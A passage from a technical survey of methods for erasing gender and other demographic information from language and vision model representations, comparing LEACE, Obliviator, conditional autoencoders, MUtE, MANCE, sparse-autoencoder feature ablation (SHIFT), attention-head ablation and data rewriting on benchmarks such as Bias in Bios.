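The obvious approach is adversarial training, which trains the whole network to make a gender classifier fail. Elazar and Goldberg found in 2018 that classifiers trained afterwards could still recover the attribute, and adversarial training later failed as a baseline for R-LACE. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, by Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, cites the 2018 result as a reason not to rely on adversarial training alone. Elazar and Goldberg's test, which trains a new nonlinear probe after the erasure, is now standard.

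Other researchers applied a fixed nonlinear map to the vectors and then erased the concept linearly in the new space. If the map includes the squares of the entries, for example, a linear eraser can equalize the average squares too. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this protects only against classifiers that are linear in the new space. A classifier that applies another nonlinear step can still find the concept.

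Two later methods, FaRM and KRaM, train a network to spread out the vectors within each group so that the groups overlap. They hide gender better, but they destroy a lot of other information. On BERT's vectors for Bias in Bios, they cut the accuracy of predicting profession from 80% to between 51% and 56%.

### What perfect erasure costs

Some loss of information is unavoidable when an eraser removes a concept completely, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) derives how much can survive. The entropy H(X), measured in bits, is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a vector X, and H(X | Z) is the number needed by someone who already knows the person's gender Z. If R is the edited vector, the mutual information I(R; X) is the number of bits that R reveals about X. The aim is to maximize I(R; X) while keeping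 I(R; Z), the information about gender, at zero.

The limit is

I(R; X) ≤ H(X | Z)

and it takes only a few steps to derive. The eraser computes R from X alone, so gender says nothing about R that X doesn't already say, and I(R; X) equals the information that R holds about X and Z together. That splits into I(R; Z), which is zero, and I(R; X | Z), the information that R gives about X to someone who knows the gender. The latter can't exceed H(X | Z), which is everything there is left to learn.

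Chowdhury and colleagues give an example with four equally common vectors, two belonging to women and two to men. Identifying a vector takes two bits, or one bit if the gender is known. The eraser maps one woman's vector and one man's vector to the same new point, and the other two vectors to a second point. Each point is as common among women as among men, so the points contain no information about gender. They retain one bit of information about the original vectors, the most possible when gender is fully removed.

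This works because the two groups' distributions are what the paper calls permutations of each other, meaning they have the same probabilities but on different vectors. Suppose instead that women's two vectors are equally common, but that 90% of men have one of theirs and 10% have the other. A fixed rule can now hide gender only by sending everybody to the same point, which keeps no information. An eraser can do better by adding randomness. For instance, it can send the men's more common vector sometimes to one point and sometimes to the other, so that each point receives half of the men. Chowdhury and colleagues use this kind of random matching when the distributions differ. In their simulations it removed the concept completely but kept less information than the limit allows.

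It is therefore possible to erase a concept perfectly and still keep some other information under fairly weak conditions. The result assumes a finite number of possible vectors, none of which occurs in both groups, and requires more possible vectors than values of the concept. Real representations easily meet this last requirement for a concept with two values, such as gender. But building the eraser also requires knowing how common each vector is. With real embeddings, Chowdhury and colleagues had to estimate this from samples, and they suspect that doing so reduced how much information they retained.

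The limit also counts every bit equally, whereas users mostly care about a particular task. Suppose women and men are equally numerous, 90% of the women are nurses, and 90% of the men are professors. If the vectors are independent of gender, a profession classifier must label the same share of women and men as nurses. If it labels half of each group as nurses, it can correctly label at most 50% of the women as nurses and 10% as professors, for an accuracy of 60%. The best accuracy for men is also 60%, and no other share gives a higher overall accuracy. So even a perfect eraser would limit profession accuracy to 60%.

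That classifier would also recognize every male nurse but only 56% of the female nurses. Hiding gender completely can therefore create a large gap in true-positive rates, and closing such gaps is one reason people use erasure.

Bias in Bios is a much milder case. Profession alone predicts gender there with 62% accuracy, and by the same arithmetic, the ceiling on profession accuracy is about 88% for equally large groups. The result also depends on the vectors. When Akbari and colleagues used profession labels to erase gender from the vectors of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, profession accuracy fell only slightly, and less than with BERT. They conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a link in the real world. This is partly right. A better representation can bring accuracy closer to the ceiling, but it can't raise the ceiling, which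 depends on the data.

### Obliviator: measuring dependence with a kernel

A method that makes vectors independent of gender needs a way to measure dependence. LEACE uses the covariance between gender and the entries of the vector, which doesn't detect differences in spread. In the one-number example, the number itself has zero covariance with gender, but its square doesn't. In general, two variables are independent exactly when every function of one has zero covariance with every function of the other.

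Nobody can check every function on a finite sample, because a jagged enough function can single out individual people and so appear to be related to anything. Akbari and colleagues therefore consider only smooth functions, which they define through a *kernel*. A kernel is a formula for how similar two vectors are. A common choice, the Gaussian kernel, gives 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) adds up the squared covariances over all the separate ways in which smooth functions of the two variables can be related. Its estimate from n people is

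HSIC ≈ (1/n²) · trace(KHLH)

where K is the table of similarities between every pair of edited vectors, L is the same table for the gender labels, and H subtracts the averages. The result is large if people who share a gender also tend to have similar vectors. With a Gaussian kernel, the true value is zero only if the vectors and gender are independent.

Obliviator tries to bring the HSIC between the edited vectors and gender down to zero. It works in rounds, each with two steps:

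1. Train a small network, the encoder, to lower the HSIC between its output and gender. At the same time, the encoder tries to raise the HSIC between its output and the things worth keeping: the original vector, the vector from the start of the round and, if available, the profession label.
2. Find the smooth functions of the encoder's output that are most strongly related to the things worth keeping but have no covariance with gender. Their values become the vectors for the next round.

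HSIC adds everything into one number, so the encoder can easily discard a weak signal, such as a detail that separates two similar professions, for a small gain elsewhere. Step 2 makes such signals more prominent before the next round of erasure. Akbari and colleagues also give this as their reason for solving the problem gradually rather than all at once.

The Obliviator paper tested each result with several nonlinear probes and reported the accuracy of the best one. Obliviator reduced that accuracy to roughly chance on all three datasets. On Bias in Bios, the best competing method left it 8 points above chance with ordinary BERT vectors and 14 points above with a version of BERT trained further on professions. Profession labels helped Obliviator keep more profession information, especially in the last rounds, when the remaining traces of gender are most mixed with other information.

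The result also depends on the data used to fit the eraser. In an experiment on tweets, Akbari and colleagues erased the writer's dialect, which serves as a stand-in for race in the dataset, and tried to preserve the tweet's sentiment. They made the proportions of the dialects increasingly unequal within each sentiment, for example with 80% of the happy tweets in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. The erasure removed more sentiment information as the sample became more unequal. A skewed sample makes dialect and sentiment look more closely related than they are, and the eraser can't separate the real part of the relation from the part created by the sampling.

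Avitan and colleagues note that Obliviator's output may have a different number of entries from the original vector. When it does, researchers can still train a classifier on the output, but they can't put it back into the network to see how the rest of the network behaves.

### The conditional autoencoder: rebuilding the vector from a code plus gender

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. An encoder turns a vector into a code, and a decoder tries to rebuild the vector from the code. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham also tell the decoder the person's gender. The code then doesn't need to contain gender for the reconstruction to succeed, so a penalty can remove it at little cost. The training objective is

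average of ‖x − d(e(x), z)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(X), Z)

where e is the encoder, d the decoder, z the gender label, and λ sets how much erasure counts relative to reconstruction. Training uses no profession labels. After training, the code e(x) serves as the erased representation, and computing it doesn't require a gender label.

Unlike Obliviator, this method uses HSIC only for erasure and not to measure what it has kept. This matters because, as Simai and colleagues show, HSIC is an unreliable measure of how much information two variables share. Multiplying every vector by a tiny number loses no information, because the multiplication can be reversed. But it brings the vectors so close together that a fixed kernel treats them as nearly identical, and HSIC falls almost to zero. The same shrinking could make a penalty on gender look satisfied when it isn't. In their simulation, they recalculated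 the kernel's scale for every batch of data, which prevents this particular problem.

Their main theorem is that the method is optimal if training succeeds completely, meaning that the decoder rebuilds every vector exactly and the code is independent of gender. The code and the gender together then determine the whole vector, so the code carries H(X | Z) bits about it. This is the most that any code independent of gender can carry, according to *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*.

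The theorem treats each vector as determined by gender and a remainder, which contains everything else, and assumes that the remainder is independent of gender. Real data rarely meet this assumption. In Bias in Bios, for example, the remainder includes profession, and 91% of the nurses are women. The assumption plays much the same role as Chowdhury and colleagues' condition about permutations. If the remainder has the same distribution for women and men, every possible woman's vector has an equally common counterpart among the men's vectors, and the eraser can map both to the same code.

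To see what happens when the assumption fails, Simai and colleagues ran a simulation in which the remainder consisted of three numbers. They varied how strongly a concept with four values was tied to one of these numbers, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). A nonlinear probe's accuracy stayed near the chance rate of 25% at every setting. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable from the code. The related number gradually became less recoverable as the tie strengthened, though most of it could still be recovered at settings up to 0.5. The method therefore seems to lose the information that overlaps with the concept and keep the rest. But the overlap in this simulation was confined to one number, and in biographies it probably involves many features.

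### MUtE and LEOPARD: giving the groups the same distribution

Another approach is to match the groups' distributions directly. LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), searches for an orthogonal projection that minimizes a kernel-based distance between the women's and men's distributions. It works best after a version of LEACE has removed the difference in averages, but it has to delete many dimensions. With BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, it reduced the accuracy of gender probes to 55.9% by keeping only 150 dimensions.

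Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, gives up the projection and reshapes each group separately. The method repeats two operations:

1. Rotate all the vectors in the same way, so that the entries mix.
2. For each entry, replace a person's value by its percentile within that person's group, and then by the value at the same percentile of a standard bell curve.

In the example where women's numbers have a standard deviation of 1 and men's of 3, step 2 solves the problem immediately. A woman at the 90th percentile for women and a man at the 90th percentile for men both get the value 1.28. Real vectors need more rounds (MUtE took 70 on Bias in Bios), because even when each entry follows a bell curve, the entries can be related differently for women and men. The rotations expose these relations. Someone who knows the group can reverse every operation, so in principle the method loses only gender. It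 can also turn a woman's vector into a corresponding man's by applying the women's steps forward and then the men's steps backward.

MUtE can choose the right percentiles only if a person's group is known, but an eraser is meant to work on people whose gender nobody has recorded. Saillenfest therefore has a classifier predict the gender and applies the steps for the predicted group. If the prediction is wrong, the vector ends up somewhere unusual. In simulations, such mistakes left visible irregularities in the edited data, although probe accuracy still fell to chance. The guarantee that the groups converge to the same distribution holds only if the classifier never errs. MUtE thus depends on gender being very easy to predict beforehand. BERT's biography vectors suit it well because probes identify gender from them with more than 99% accuracy.

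The results depend on the dataset. On Bias in Bios, classifiers trained on MUtE's vectors were 70.2% accurate on professions, well above the 55.4% for FaRM and 51.2% for KRaM. On the dialect data, classifiers were slightly less accurate on sentiment with MUtE (71.0%) than with FaRM (73.3%) or KRaM (73.1%).

### MANCE: staying close to natural vectors

The methods above all reshape the vectors as a whole, but MANCE moves each vector in small steps meant to keep it among the vectors that a model produces for real text. Avitan and colleagues assume that such vectors fill only a thin, curved region of the space, called a manifold. An edit that pushes a vector out of this region may damage information unrelated to gender. The researchers can't list everything that should be preserved, so they use closeness to vectors from real text as a substitute.

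Each round goes as follows:

1. Take a nonlinear gender probe, which MANCE retrains from scratch every eight rounds. For each vector, compute the probe's gradient, the direction in which a small move changes its prediction fastest.
2. Find the vector's nearest neighbors among the original, unedited vectors, and use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which they vary. These directions approximate the manifold near that point.
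3. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies along these directions, and give more weight to directions in which the neighbors vary more. Scale the result to length 1 and call it u.
4. Replace x by x − λ(u · x)u. The number λ is set separately for each vector, so that the move is never longer than a fixed fraction of the average distance to the neighbors.

With λ = 1, step 4 would be the orthogonal projection from the linear methods, except that MANCE chooses a new direction for every biography in every round. If the gradient points straight out of the manifold, step 3 keeps nothing, and the method has no supported direction to follow.

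Avitan and colleagues ran MANCE on vectors from the middle layers of 13 language models. They erased gender, sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and response safety from each model's vectors, for a total of 39 settings. For each setting, they reported the lowest leakage a method reached within a limit on damage, meaning the loss of accuracy on a control concept such as profession. With at most 1 point of damage, adding MANCE after LEACE reduced average leakage from 19.1 to 1.5 points. Adding MANCE reduced it from 15.2 to 1.8 points for INLP, and from 11.5 to 1.6 for IGBP, which moves vectors toward the decision boundary of a nonlinear probe.

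The strongest version, MANCE++, applies LEACE and CovMatch first. Its advantage was clearest for gender, which is closely tied to the control concept, profession. With at most 5 points of damage, MANCE++ brought gender probes to within half a point of chance on 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so on none. With at most 1 point of damage, MANCE++ did so on only 3. Linear erasers were enough to remove sycophancy.

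To check whether the manifold matters, Avitan and colleagues built a version that follows the whole gradient. Under a limit of 3 points of damage, this version left an average of 9.8 points of leakage and exceeded the limit in 9 of the 39 settings. MANCE++ left about zero leakage and exceeded the limit in 2. This supports their idea, but the version without the manifold also uses a single λ for every vector, so some of its damage may come from steps that were too long for particular vectors.

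Two other details make MANCE's figures look somewhat better than they should. Avitan and colleagues scored every step of each method on the test examples and reported the step that scored best. This inflates the results of any method that proceeds in many steps, including Obliviator and INLP. Their tables are also inconsistent about Obliviator. One lists only 13 of the 39 settings as within the 1-point damage limit, all with no leakage. Another lists all 39 as within the limit, with an average leakage of 4.3 points and 13 at chance. Both tables show that Obliviator fully hid the concept in 13 settings, but a reader can't tell how badly it did in the others.

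MANCE is also slow. It took about eight minutes for gender on a high-end graphics processor, compared with a few seconds for LEACE.

### How the results compare

Several of these papers report results for BERT's vectors on Bias in Bios. Always guessing the larger gender group would be right for about 53.5% of the test biographies.

| Method | Gender probe accuracy | Profession accuracy | Figures from |
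|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| MUtE | 53.2% | 70.2% | Saillenfest |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
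| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

The autoencoder kept 13 to 18 points more profession accuracy than Obliviator at the same level of gender accuracy, without using profession labels. It also did better on the other three models Simai and colleagues tested. On Llama, however, they made the comparison at a gender accuracy of about 63%, where erasure was far from complete.

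The table can't be used to rank methods across papers, because the papers train their probes differently and a weaker probe makes any eraser look better. A few points of gender accuracy can also matter a lot, because removing the last traces of gender tends to reduce task accuracy the most. MUtE's 70.2% at a gender accuracy of 53.2% might therefore be better or worse than the autoencoder's 74% at 56%. The figures for Obliviator come from a paper on a competing method, and Obliviator may have been tuned less carefully than that method.

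MANCE is even harder to compare with the other methods, because Avitan and colleagues used other models, middle layers and only 7,200 training examples for each setting. Their results for Obliviator are consistent with those of Akbari and colleagues, who found that it does hide gender. The table suggests that, for BERT, Obliviator brings gender prediction down to chance only when profession accuracy drops by around 20 points. If so, it will fail any test that allows a drop of only 5 points.

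Language-model agents have also started to invent erasers. d_model, a group that trains agents to research model internals, asked its agents to beat existing erasure algorithms under the same experimental constraints. The group reports that the agents' algorithms outperformed LEACE against nonlinear probes and were just as surgical. LEACE is a low bar, since it was not designed to stop nonlinear probes and even the simple CovMatch step halves what they can recover. A comparison with MANCE++ or the autoencoder would be much more informative.

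### Why a probe at chance is not a proof

All these results depend on the probes used, and stronger ones might still detect gender. HSIC doesn't require choosing a particular probe, but researchers can only estimate it from a sample, and a small estimate doesn't prove that the true value is zero. Simai and colleagues state that their theorem describes codes that meet its conditions but doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

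The published figures for MUtE are a good example of what a probe can miss. A nonlinear probe identified gender from MUtE's vectors with 53.2% accuracy, no better than always guessing the larger group. Saillenfest also trained a profession classifier on the edited vectors and compared how often it assigned each profession to women and to men. The differences summed to 0.391 over the 28 professions, down from 0.572 before the erasure. If the vectors were independent of gender, the sum would be close to zero.

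With a sum of 0.391, the best guess of gender from the predicted profession alone would be right about 60% of the time if there were equal numbers of women and men (0.5 + 0.391/4), and at least 56% of the time with the actual proportions. The gender probe did worse, even though its input was the entire vector. The profession labels probably led the profession classifier to use features that are only weakly related to gender and that the gender probe had not learned to use.

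## Can the features that carry gender be switched off one by one?

The erasers described so far work on a vector as a whole. Another approach splits each vector into many features, small parts that a person can interpret, and deletes only the ones about gender. In the nurse-and-professor test, this made a classifier trained on confounded data as accurate as the oracle classifier. Results are mixed in more open-ended tasks, and switching off the wrong features can make a model more biased.

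### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of *features*:

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each v is a fixed direction of length 1. Each f is a feature's activation, a number that is zero or positive and depends on the input. The vector b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the autoencoder does not reproduce.

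Marks and colleagues gave their autoencoders for Pythia-70M 64 times as many features as the vectors have entries, or 32,768 features for 512 entries. For any one word, typically fewer than 200 of them are active. Training produces this sparsity by minimizing

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where x̂ is the reconstruction, meaning everything in the sum except the error. The first term penalizes poor reconstructions, and the second penalizes activation, so most features stay at zero most of the time. Training needs no labels. Marks and colleagues used about 2 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and trained 19 autoencoders for different parts of the network. The errors accounted for between 1% and 17% of the variance in the vectors.

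Some features are active on "she" and "her" even though the training objective has no term for gender. Pronouns are common, so a feature like this is an efficient way to describe many vectors.

*Ablating* a feature means setting its activation to zero, which changes x to x − f(x)v and leaves the other features and the error unchanged. The similar-looking orthogonal projection x − (u · x)u removes the component along u from every vector, whereas an ablation changes only the vectors in which the feature is active. Suppose the vector for "she" in a nurse's biography is 2 × (female pronoun) + 0.5 × (hospital) + other terms. Ablating the pronoun feature removes the first term and keeps the rest. The vector for "ward" in the next sentence doesn't change unless the pronoun feature is active there too.

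Ablation gives no guarantee like LEACE's. Gender may remain in features that nobody ablated, or in the error.

### SHIFT, step by step

SHIFT, or Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming, is meant for cases where all the training examples are confounded. Marks and colleagues applied it as follows:

1. Train a profession classifier on confounded biographies, in this case the biased linear classifier for Pythia-70M described earlier.
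2. Find the features that most affect the classifier's output on those same biographies.
3. Have a person look at each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero wherever they occur in the network.
5. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same confounded biographies, using vectors from the edited network.

The exact way to do step 2 would be to zero one feature, run the network again and see how much the classifier's loss changes. With 19 autoencoders there are more than 600,000 features, so this would take far too long. Marks and colleagues estimated the change instead:

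effect of zeroing a feature ≈ (0 − f) × (slope of the loss with respect to f)

If a feature has an activation of 2, and the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit of activation, zeroing the feature should raise the loss by about 0.6. A single backward pass through the network gives the slopes for many features. Since the slope can change between 2 and 0, the researchers averaged it over ten points in between. They then added up each feature's effects over the words of a biography, averaged the totals over biographies, and kept the 67 features above a threshold.

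For step 3 they used Neuronpedia, a website that shows the passages in which a feature is most active and the words it makes the model more likely to predict. One feature was active on female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née", so they ablated it. They kept another that was active on "RN" and "nurse". Many of the others detected gendered pronouns or names. In all, they judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the task.

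They repeated the procedure with Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model from Google for which autoencoders were already public. In this model they found 46 features and ablated 43. They excluded features that are active mainly on the marker at the start of a text because nobody could tell what these features represent, even though they can have large effects.

### Results and baselines

The table gives three percentages on the balanced test set, in this order: profession accuracy, the share of outputs that match the person's gender, and worst-group accuracy. The ideal value for the second is 50%.

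| Method | Information used besides the confounded biographies | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded classifier | None | 61.9 / 87.4 / 24.4 | 67.7 / 81.9 / 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | Autoencoders | 61.8 / 87.5 / 24.4 | 67.3 / 82.3 / 18.0 |
| Keyword probe | Twenty words about the professions | 83.3 / 60.1 / 67.7 | 90.2 / 50.1 / 86.7 |
| SHIFT | Autoencoders and human judgment | 88.5 / 54.0 / 76.0 | 76.0 / 51.5 / 50.0 |
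| SHIFT, then retraining | Autoencoders and human judgment | 93.1 / 52.0 / 89.0 | 95.0 / 52.4 / 92.9 |
| Features chosen with labels | Autoencoders and balanced labeled data | 88.5 / 54.3 / 62.9 | 80.8 / 53.7 / 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with labels | Balanced labeled data | 75.5 / 73.2 / 41.5 | 65.1 / 84.3 / 5.6 |
| Oracle classifier | Balanced labeled data | 93.0 / 49.4 / 91.9 | 95.0 / 50.6 / 93.1 |

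With retraining, SHIFT matched the oracle's profession accuracy on both models without using any labeled male nurses or female professors. Retraining could have undone the improvement because it uses the same confounded biographies, so the new classifier could have learned gender again if it had still been easy to detect. The new classifier's outputs matched gender only 52% of the time, so the ablation had removed enough gender information to prevent this.

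This doesn't measure leakage, though. A new probe trained to predict gender might still succeed on the edited vectors, because the ablation leaves in the autoencoders' errors and the features with small effects on the classifier.

On Gemma, ablation alone worked much less well. Because the four groups are equally large, the figures imply that the edited classifier was right for about 78% of male professors and female nurses and 75% of male nurses and female professors, so it had almost stopped following the stereotype. But within the second pair, it was right for only half of one group and about 99% of the other, probably because it had started to predict one profession too often, whatever the person's gender. Zeroing 43 features shifts the vectors, so a boundary fitted to the old vectors may be in the wrong place, which retraining corrects.

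Marks and colleagues also chose a hard case. Many of Gemma's layers did equally well on the confounded data, so they used the balanced set to pick the layer where the original classifier generalized worst. They did not use the balanced set to tune SHIFT itself.

Ablating the same number of random features did nothing, so the method depends on which features are chosen. Human judgment worked about as well as labeled data for choosing them. When Marks and colleagues instead ablated the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set, profession accuracy on Pythia was the same as with the human-chosen features, and worst-group accuracy was 13 points lower. On Gemma, choosing features with labels worked somewhat better than human judgment.

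Individual neurons, the network's own units, were a poor substitute for features. Crowd workers rated the interpretability of neurons and features from 0 to 100. Among those with large effects on the profession classifier, neurons averaged 36.0 and features 81.5. Marks and colleagues gave up on a version of SHIFT with neurons because they couldn't tell which ones to remove. Even using labeled data to choose the neurons worked badly, because the neurons most involved in predicting gender also helped to predict profession.

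The keyword probe is the most serious alternative to SHIFT in the table. It measures how similar a biography's vector is to the vectors of twenty words, such as "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation", and trains a classifier on those twenty numbers alone. Like SHIFT, it needs no counterexamples and no knowledge of the misleading cue, but unlike SHIFT, it needs no autoencoder. Retrained SHIFT beat it by 21 points of worst-group accuracy on Pythia but by only 6 on Gemma-2-2B. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* extends the comparison to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2-9B, where the keyword probe scored 91.5% and retrained SHIFT 90.3%. SHIFT's advantage may well disappear in larger models, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

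The original comparison omits an even simpler baseline, deleting the gendered words from the biographies. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that this works about as well as SHIFT. It also reports that ablating just the ten features at the embedding layer, where each word's vector doesn't yet depend on its context, gives 85.6% profession accuracy. Marks accepted the criticism and replied that SHIFT can at least expose a cue that nobody had noticed, whereas word deletion requires knowing the cue in advance.

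### What SHIFT needs

Most methods for removing a misleading cue need labeled examples in which the cue would lead to the wrong answer. SHIFT doesn't need these examples or a list of suspected cues. The person in step 3 only has to know what the task is about. If the classifier had relied on the length of the biographies or on British spelling, the same inspection might have revealed it.

The method needs autoencoders for the model in question, which take a lot of compute to train, though only once. The features also have to be readable, which is partly luck, because a classifier could rely on a feature that nobody can interpret or on the autoencoder's error. Finally, someone has to judge which features are relevant, and Marks and colleagues note that these labels may vary between annotators. A "female pronoun" feature is easy to judge for a profession classifier, but a "works part-time"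 feature would be harder, because it might both help to identify the profession and correlate with gender.

Later work has automated or shortened some of the steps. "Scalable Circuit Learning" skips the attribution through the network and fits a sparse linear classifier directly to the features at one layer. A person then looks for gender among the features with the largest weights. On Gemma-2-9B, this took 107 seconds of computing instead of 908, not counting the person's time. Profession accuracy after retraining was 96.9%, compared with 96.0% for SHIFT.

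*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, replaces the person who chooses the features with a probe trained to predict gender, and ablates the features that contribute most to the probe's output. This is convenient for scoring many autoencoders, and gender should be easier to remove cleanly from those that represent gender and profession with separate features. But this version requires gender labels and a known cue, so it loses the main advantages of the original method.

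### Does the autoencoder's training text supply the missing examples?

The claim that SHIFT works without counterexamples depends on what counts as data. Marks and colleagues interpreted the features using passages from the Pile, which they acknowledge is additional unlabeled text, but they used no additional labels and no other biographies from the dataset.

In an online discussion of the method, a reader objected that the Pile must contain plenty of male nurses and female professors. If a feature is active on "she" in passages about all kinds of people, the person inspecting it can tell that it tracks gender and not nursing. On this view, the Pile provides the examples that the training set lacks, though without labels.

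Marks replied that the confounded biographies alone would have worked about as well for interpreting the features. Anyone who saw a feature active only on female pronouns would conclude that it detects them. The biographies could not rule out a feature that detects female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but Marks called that "a bit of a crazy hypothesis". Marks conceded that larger models and subtler behavior might make such alternatives harder to dismiss.

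This answer is convincing about interpretation, but the reader also asked about training the autoencoder, where the objection is stronger. Suppose two features at right angles always occur together, each with an activation of 1, so that they add 2 to the activation penalty. A single feature pointing halfway between them could represent both with an activation of √2, or about 1.4. The penalty therefore favors merging two concepts that always occur together in the training text, and nobody could then ablate one without the other.

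The danger is probably small for gender in biographies. "She" and "nurse" are different words with their own vectors, so one would often appear without the other even in confounded text. The danger would be larger for concepts that don't correspond to particular words. Training the autoencoders only on the confounded biographies and running SHIFT again would test this directly. Until then, it is safest to say that SHIFT needs no labeled counterexamples but benefits from general text in which the two concepts vary separately.

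### Removing stereotypes without removing recognition

Unlike a profession classifier, a general-purpose language model sometimes needs information about gender. It should be able to tell that "Maria" is usually a woman's name without assuming that an engineer is a man. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether ablating features can remove such assumptions without removing what the model knows about names.

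They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or professions and told it to attach a label to each, such as a gender, a race or a level of education. The names task has right answers, and the model got 87.3% of genders and 94.9% of races right. For professions, Shan and Mueller measured how far the model's answers were from an even split between the groups. For education they used US labor statistics as the reference instead. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

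KL = Σ P(c) log(P(c) / R(c))

where P(c) is the share of answers in category c and R(c) is the share in the reference. It is zero when the two match.

They selected the top 100 features in each layer in two main ways. *Attribution* selects features whose removal would most change the probability of the model's answer, much like step 2 of SHIFT. *Correlation* selects features whose activation goes up or down with a demographic label. They also tried the features that both methods selected. Nobody judged whether the features were relevant.

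| Features ablated | Change in bias about professions | Change in accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, by attribution | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Race, by attribution | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Race, by correlation | Very small reduction | −14.5% |
| Race, selected by both | Up to more than +95% | Little change |
| Education, by attribution | +75.5% | Not applicable |
| Education, by correlation | −30.7% | Not applicable |

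The gender and race features in the first two rows come from the names task, and those in the third row come from the professions task. For gender and race, switching off the features chosen by attribution reduced bias while the model could still recognize names, as Shan and Mueller had hoped. They conclude that stereotyping and recognition use separate mechanisms.

For gender, though, the effect is small. If a model labels members of a profession as men 90% of the time, a 6.1% reduction in the divergence lowers this only to about 89%. Results for nearly all professions did not change at all, and those for a few, such as cook, chief executive and supervisor, improved. For race, the answers became more even for engineers and sheriffs and less even for janitors and carpenters.

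On education, the attribution ablation made the model answer "Bachelor's" far too often, including for every teacher. Without the features that helped it distinguish between professions, the model defaulted to the most common answer, which Shan and Mueller call "prior collapse". The same ablation reduced gender bias by 9.7% and race bias by 9.4%, so anyone who measured only those would have thought it a success.

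The features with the largest attributions are a problem for SHIFT because they were active on formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language, and seldom on explicit mentions of a group. A person looking for pronouns and names would probably have kept them. The human judgment was easy in the nurse-and-professor test because the features that mattered looked like gender, but stereotypes in a larger model may depend on features that don't.

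### Switching off attention heads in an image model

Researchers can also ablate larger components, which doesn't require an autoencoder. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026), Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues did this with CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in the same space. CLIP's image network has 384 attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the picture. The researchers used CLIP to identify the professions of people in 25,416 photographs.

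To find heads that carry gender, they compared each head's output with CLIP's representations of the professions' names and of phrases such as "feminine face". They then replaced the output of each of four selected heads with its average over all the photographs, so that it was the same for every photograph.

They measured bias with Cramér's V, which here describes how strongly the predicted profession depends on gender among people with the same true profession. It runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the strongest possible relation). Ablating the four heads lowered the average V from 0.381 to 0.362, a reduction of 5%, and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. Ablating four random heads from the same layers left V at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002 over ten draws.

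The comparison somewhat favors the selected heads, because Yasser and colleagues chose the thresholds for selecting them to minimize V on the same photographs. But the reduction is nearly ten times the standard deviation of the random draws, so it is unlikely to be only luck.

Although the average change was small, the change for doctors was large. Before the ablation, the model labeled 78.2% of female doctors and 39.4% of male doctors as nurses. Afterwards the figures were 55.3% and 36.7%, and a single head in the last layer accounted for most of the improvement. However, accuracy on actual nurses fell by 5.4 points because the model labeled more of them as doctors. Ablating an attention head removes everything it carries, which is much more than gender. Yasser and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to locate bias and advise against using it to correct bias.

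The same procedure hardly worked for age. Ablating three heads selected for age lowered V only from 0.224 to 0.222, and the model was still twice as accurate on young guards as on older ones. Age may be spread over more of the network than gender, or the comparison with phrases such as "elderly" may be a poor way to find it.

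## How can gender be removed from the data instead?

Anyone who can retrain a model can change its training text instead of its representations, so that the text no longer reveals gender or gender no longer predicts the answer. The newest methods use a language model to write the new text. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) swapped the gendered words in news sentences, had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rephrase the results with more context, and trained five smaller models on the rephrased sentences.

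The rephrasing mostly helped the models' English. BERT originally chose a meaningful completion of a sentence over a meaningless one 79.9% of the time. Training on plainly swapped sentences lowered this to 68.4%, while training on rephrased ones lowered it only to 78.7%. The share of cases where BERT chose a stereotyped completion over an anti-stereotyped one fell only slightly, from 60.0% to 58.6% with plain swapping and 57.8% with rephrasing, where 50% would mean it chose both equally often. On Bias in Bios, the gap between women and men was about the same with either kind of sentence.

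Even these methods build on simpler ones. The basic operations are deleting gendered words, swapping them, rewriting the text to be gender-neutral, and balancing the number of women and men. The following invented biography, with the label "nurse", shows what each one does:

> Mrs. Ana Reyes earned her Bachelor of Science in 2007. She runs a clinic with her husband.

### Deleting names, pronouns and titles

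De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the subject's first name, the forms of "he" and "she", and the titles Mr, Mrs and Ms. Ana's biography becomes:

> Reyes earned Bachelor of Science in 2007. runs a clinic with husband.

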